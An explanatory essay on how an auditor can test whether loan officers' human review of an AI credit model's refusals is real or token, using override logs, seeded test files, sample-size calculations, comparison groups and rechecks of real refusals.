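Suppose the invented lender tells its regulator that two officers review all 3,000 red files each month and may overturn any of them. An auditor has to find out whether this is true and whether the reviews help applicants. The procedure manual isn't enough to tell, because a token review and a real one can have the same manual.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*, describe two approaches. An auditor can go through a checklist, asking for example whether the officers have had training, or can test whether the officers detect bad outputs and override them. Checklists take less effort, but a lender may pass one even if its oversight does not work. Tests take time and expertise, and the lender may have to repeat them when it changes its model or staff. Langer and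 colleagues suggest adding a test when the checklist gives no clear answer.

A checklist is more useful for showing that human review of credit decisions doesn't work than for showing that it does. Review is inadequate if the officer has no power to approve a loan, but an officer with power, training and time may still miss every error. An audit can therefore start with documents and logs, then use experiments if these don't settle the question.

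### What the lender claims

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework with three increasingly demanding ways for human oversight to be effective. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits, much as a risk analyst does with a yellow file. In error detection, a person spots a bad output and decides whether to override it. In synergy, people and the system together do better than either would alone.

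The evidence an auditor needs depends on what the lender claims its human review does. If the claim is that the model hands unclear cases to officers, the auditor only has to check whether those cases reach an officer who can decide them. If the claim is synergy, meaning that officers and the model decide better together than either does alone, the auditor has to compare their joint decisions with those of the model alone and the officers alone. This lender claims error detection, because it says its officers find flawed refusals among the red files.

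### Which decisions an officer can change

The auditor first traces a few real refusals from the application form to the refusal letter and asks at each step who could have changed the result. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, has useful questions about how reviewers can go against the algorithm, whether they can disregard, correct or add to its data, and whether they can get information it lacks.

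The timing of the review also matters. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) warns that if a firm misidentifies the actual decision, it can easily misjudge whether a person was involved at the right point. If the software sends the refusal letter before the loan officer opens the file, the officer is reviewing a decision the lender has already made.

A test of human review should map the steps that lead to a refusal separately from those that lead to an approval. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes, in its findings on recruitment, how a hiring manager may weigh up a successful candidate's answers but reject another candidate with a click because of a low score. Similarly, a lender's officers could study every loan they grant while nobody studies the refusals.

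Writing down who does what can also expose gaps in responsibility. When Gaube and colleagues tried their documentation template on a hiring process, they found that responsibility could become diffuse because two people had the same formal duty to oversee the system. Similarly, a bank's adviser and risk analyst could each assume the other had checked the payslip.

The auditor should then ask an officer to overturn a red result in a test account. If the system blocks the change and she cannot pass the file to anyone who can make it, the review is token and the audit can stop.

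### What the logs can and cannot show

In *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, the ICO expects firms to log each override and the reasons for it. Suppose the lender logs 60 overrides in a month, or 2 percent of the red files. At least three very different situations would produce that figure.

| Situation | Flawed refusals among 3,000 | Overrides | Flawed refusals corrected | Flawed refusals missed |
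|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent model, careful officers | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Weaker model, officers who catch only obvious errors | 300 | 60 | 60 | 240 |
| Weaker model, officers who override at random | 300 | 60 | 6 | 294 |

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about software, suggests comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. It says that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. This test is too strict for a small batch, which may contain no errors, but reasonable for a month's 3,000 red files.

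An auditor learns more from the full distribution of time per file than from the average. The lender's average of 5.9 minutes could mean that officers spend about six minutes on every file, or that they spend one minute on 2,700 files and 50 minutes on the other 300. The second pattern may be better if the quick look picks out the right 300, but the auditor would have to test whether it does.

Reading officers' written reasons is a better test than counting completed fields. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of cases in which the officer agreed with the AI, to check for rubber-stamping. An auditor could shuffle the reasons from 20 files and ask a colleague to match each one to its file. "Risk too high" would fit all 20, while "payslip confirms €2,500, statement shows one loan" would fit only one.

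A lender can use its logs to identify officers whose reviews need a closer look. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes early British advice that monitoring should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they made a genuine assessment. But the lender cannot tell from the logs which refusals were flawed, so it cannot count how many the officers missed.

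### Placing seeded cases

A seeded case is a test file with a known error that the auditor places among real files. The auditor needs two kinds of flawed file, as well as control files in which the model's recommendation is correct.

- **Wrong data.** The auditor takes an old application that the lender's rules approve and adds an error that turns it red, such as a loan listed twice. The bank statement in the file shows only one loan. The right answer is certain, because the rules approve the corrected file.
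- **An omitted fact.** The recorded data are accurate, but the applicant has a pension starting in ten months. In some files a letter mentions it. In others the officer can learn of it only by asking, so someone has to play the applicant and answer the phone.
- **A correct recommendation.** The file looks like the others, but the lender should refuse the loan. Some of these files should contain something odd but harmless, or officers could score well by overturning everything unusual.

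The Dutch Data Protection Authority gives two examples that would make good test files. In one, a misplaced comma makes an ordinary amount look suspiciously large. In the other, an address field is empty because the person's address is protected.

Test cases with omitted facts need more preparation, because no rule sets how much a future pension is worth. The auditor should use such a case only if two experienced officers who are not being tested agree beforehand that the fact justifies approval.

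Seeded cases can also reveal favouritism. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that overrides can leave members of protected groups worse off than the model alone would. The log alone can't establish favouritism, because officers may overturn more refusals for one group when more of that group's refusals are flawed. If the auditor sends different officers the same file under different names and their decisions consistently differ by name, the applicant's finances can't be the reason.

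The ICO's toolkit lists a similar test, "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information, as optional. The lender must make sure that test files never reach a credit bureau and that no money goes out when an officer approves one.

### How many files the test needs

Suppose the officers catch 40 of 100 seeded errors. Their true catch rate could be higher or lower, because another 100 files would have given a slightly different result. The usual 95 percent interval is 0.4 ± 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100), or roughly 30 to 50 percent. This result would refute a lender's claim that its officers catch three quarters of errors, but not a claim that they catch 45 percent.

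Comparing two groups takes more files than many people expect. To tell a catch rate of 40 percent from one of 60 percent, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.2² ≈ 94 files,

or 95 to be on the safe side. The 1.96 limits the risk of seeing a difference where none exists to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one (called 80 percent power). Telling 40 percent from 50 would take about 385 files in each group.

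These formulas apply when results are independent from file to file, but an officer who misses one duplicated loan will probably miss the next. If each officer judges ten files and a tenth of the variation in results comes from differences between officers, the number of files needed in each group rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 180. A test of only two officers provides little evidence about how well their replacements would do.

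### Catching errors without overturning everything

An officer could catch every seeded error by approving every file, so the test includes control files to expose this. The table applies two officers' test results to the lender's 300 flawed and 2,700 sound refusals. As before, 5 percent of applicants with flawed refusals and 20 percent of those with sound ones would default if approved, and the lender earns €600 on a loan that is repaid and loses €6,000 on one that defaults.

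| | Lenient officer | Cautious officer |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed test files overturned | 80% | 40% |
| Sound test files overturned | 60% | 1% |
| Flawed refusals corrected in a month | 240 | 120 |
| Sound refusals overturned in a month | 1,620 | 27 |
| Effect on the lender's profit | −€1,100,000 | +€13,000 |

The lenient officer has twice the catch rate, but about 324 of the people she wrongly approves would default, and the loan would leave many of them worse off. Gaube and colleagues treat this kind of monitoring as signal detection, the problem of telling a real signal from noise. A standard measure of how well someone does this, *d′*, converts both percentages into standard deviations of a normal curve and subtracts the second from the first. It is 0.6 for the lenient officer, 2.1 for the cautious one and 0 for anyone who overturns files at random.

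Even the cautious officer's work would start to lose money if she overturned more than 1.7 percent of sound refusals. Overturning a sound refusal costs the lender €720 on average, while correcting a flawed one earns it €270, and there are nine times as many sound refusals. A hundred control files are too few to check whether she stays below 1.7 percent, since an officer who overturns none of them could still have a true rate of up to about 3 percent. If she overturns none of 300, that upper limit falls to about 1 percent.

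The auditor should record separately whether the officer questioned a file and whether she changed the outcome. Questioning a sound refusal takes a phone call and perhaps half an hour. Officers who question many files but approve only after checking the answers they get may be doing their job well.

### Judging the same files without the recommendation

If officers catch 40 percent of the errors, they may be missing the rest because they defer to the model or because the errors are hard to find. A tester can separate these explanations by having a second group of officers judge the same files without seeing the model's recommendation.

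If the second group catches 60 percent, with no more false alarms, the recommendation is probably leading officers to overlook or dismiss errors they could otherwise find. If it catches 40 percent, the same as the first group, deference is not the main problem, and the lender should look at officers' training, the time they have and the contents of the file. The false alarms matter because officers who do not see a recommendation to decline may approve more applications of every kind, including those that should be declined.

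The comparison can be misleading if the second group knows that the model rejected all the files, or if one group is more skilled than the other. To prevent the first problem, the auditor has to mix in some files that the model approved. One solution to the second is to split the files into two halves and show each group the model's recommendations for a different half. Every officer then works both with and without recommendations, and nobody judges the same file twice.

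The European Commission's research centre has published a comparison of this kind, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). In the study, 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany made 12 choices, each between two applicants. Of these professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had advice from one that used both and favoured men and Germans.

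The lending task used real money. The applicants had earlier received a small sum that was tripled, and had decided how much to repay. Each banker earned the amount that one of their chosen applicants had repaid.

Participants often departed from the AI's advice. Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. As a result, they earned no more than the people who decided alone, though most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI.

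Participants who decided without AI somewhat favoured women, while those advised by the discriminatory AI favoured men. The AI's bias influenced their decisions even though they rejected much of its advice. An auditor who saw only those overrides might have concluded that the participants were independent.

Participants in the experiment had no wrong data or omitted facts to find, and they chose between two strangers in a game, which is unlike reviewing a loan file. The experiment shows what can be learned from a comparison group that doesn't see the recommendation, but it doesn't estimate how many flawed refusals bank officers catch.

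A variant that takes less work has each officer record her own judgment before she sees the recommendation, which *Builder, Defender, Breaker* lists as a condition for effective review. The auditor can then count how often she abandons a correct judgment. But recording a judgment first may change how she responds to the model, so the result may not apply to officers who normally see the recommendation straight away.

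### Finding out why an officer missed an error

Gaube and colleagues list five preconditions for successful oversight. The person must have the right information, notice it, interpret it correctly, be able to act, and have an action available that is practical in the circumstances. The auditor can use this list to sort the missed cases. Here is how it applies to the duplicated loan.

| What went wrong | What the auditor finds | What might fix it |
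|---|---|---|
| Information was unavailable | The screen showed only the total debt, with no bank statement | List each debt separately |
| The officer did not notice it | The statement was attached, but she never opened it | More time, or a prompt to check |
| She misinterpreted it | She read the statement and assumed the second loan was at another bank | Training with known errors |
| She could not act | She noted the duplicate but had no permission to correct it | Authority to change data |
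| Acting was impractical | A correction took 40 minutes and put her behind target | A faster process and a lighter workload |

### Rechecking real refusals

Seeded cases show how officers handle errors the auditor thought of. To learn about the errors that actually occur, the auditor has to recheck real refusals. The people rechecking them should not see the officer's or the model's decision, and they should contact the applicant, because otherwise they will miss the same facts the officer missed.

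Suppose they examine all 60 of the month's overrides and find that 50 corrected a flawed refusal. They then recheck a random 200 of the 2,940 refusals the officers confirmed and find that 17, or 8.5 percent, were flawed. This suggests about 250 flawed refusals among all the confirmed ones, so the officers caught 50 of about 300 flawed refusals, or 17 percent. Allowing for sampling error, the true figure is probably between 12 and 27 percent. At half an hour a file, the 260 rechecks take 130 hours.

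This result explains the 2 percent override rate by ruling out the possibility that the model was too accurate to need more overrides. It also provides a check on the seeded cases. If officers caught 40 percent of the seeded errors but only 17 percent of the real ones, the seeded errors were probably too easy to spot.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) proposes judging human review partly by whether reviewers could change outcomes. The auditor should therefore check that, after each reversed refusal, the lender offered the applicant a loan and corrected the record that caused the error.

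Tracking repayment also helps, though it takes a year or more, gives only a rough answer and covers only applicants who got a loan. If the 50 borrowers each had a 5 percent risk of default, two or three defaults would be normal and even five would not be surprising. Six or more would suggest officers were too generous, especially about omitted facts.

### What result counts as token review

No law sets a pass mark for human review. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, firms could present almost any arrangement as compliant and justify it afterwards as the best possible. The auditor and the lender should therefore agree on the pass mark before testing starts. Under the ICO's toolkit, a test plan should state the sample size, the target accuracy and the tolerance for error.

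Any of these results would be strong evidence of token review:

- Officers overturn flawed and sound files at about the same rate, such as 4 percent and 3 percent.
- Officers catch 5 percent of errors when they see the recommendation, while colleagues who do not see it catch 60 percent.
- Officers flag 40 of 100 errors, but the lender changes the outcome in only three cases.

If both groups catch only 5 percent, the officers are not deferring to the model, but the review is still token if they lack the time or information to do better.

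An officer who overturns 40 percent of flawed refusals and 1 percent of sound ones is carrying out a real review, but she still leaves 180 of the 300 flawed refusals in place. Her employer could fairly say that a person reviews its decisions, but not that her review protects most of the applicants it wrongly refuses.

### How the test can mislead

Officers may recognise the test files. Invented applicants may have suspiciously round figures or no account history, and 20 of them may arrive on the same day. The auditor can spread the test files over several months and compare how long officers spend on them with how long they spend on real ones. If the median is 12 minutes for test files and four for real ones, the officers have probably worked out which are which. Officers should know that the lender uses test files, but not when. Knowing this may make them more careful with every file, which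 is good for applicants as long as the testing continues.

The seeded errors may also differ from real ones, because errors that are easy to invent, such as a misplaced comma, can also be easy to spot. Suppose officers catch 90 percent of wrong data and 10 percent of omitted facts. A test with equal numbers of each gives a catch rate of 50 percent. If four out of five real errors are omitted facts and the rest are wrong data, officers catch only 26 percent of real errors. The auditor should report a catch rate for each kind of error and weight the overall rate by the mix found when rechecking real refusals.

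Override targets can do the most damage. A manager who is told that a 2 percent override rate is suspiciously low may ask for 5 percent, or 150 overrides a month. An officer who has found 60 flawed refusals must then overturn another 90. If she overturns sound refusals, the lender loses about €65,000 a month, even though its override log looks better. A bonus for catching seeded errors creates a similar problem unless it also accounts for false alarms.

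The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study complained that they rarely learned whether their decisions had been right. A lender can use seeded cases to give its own officers this feedback. It can show each officer the errors she missed soon after she missed them, without letting her score affect her pay.
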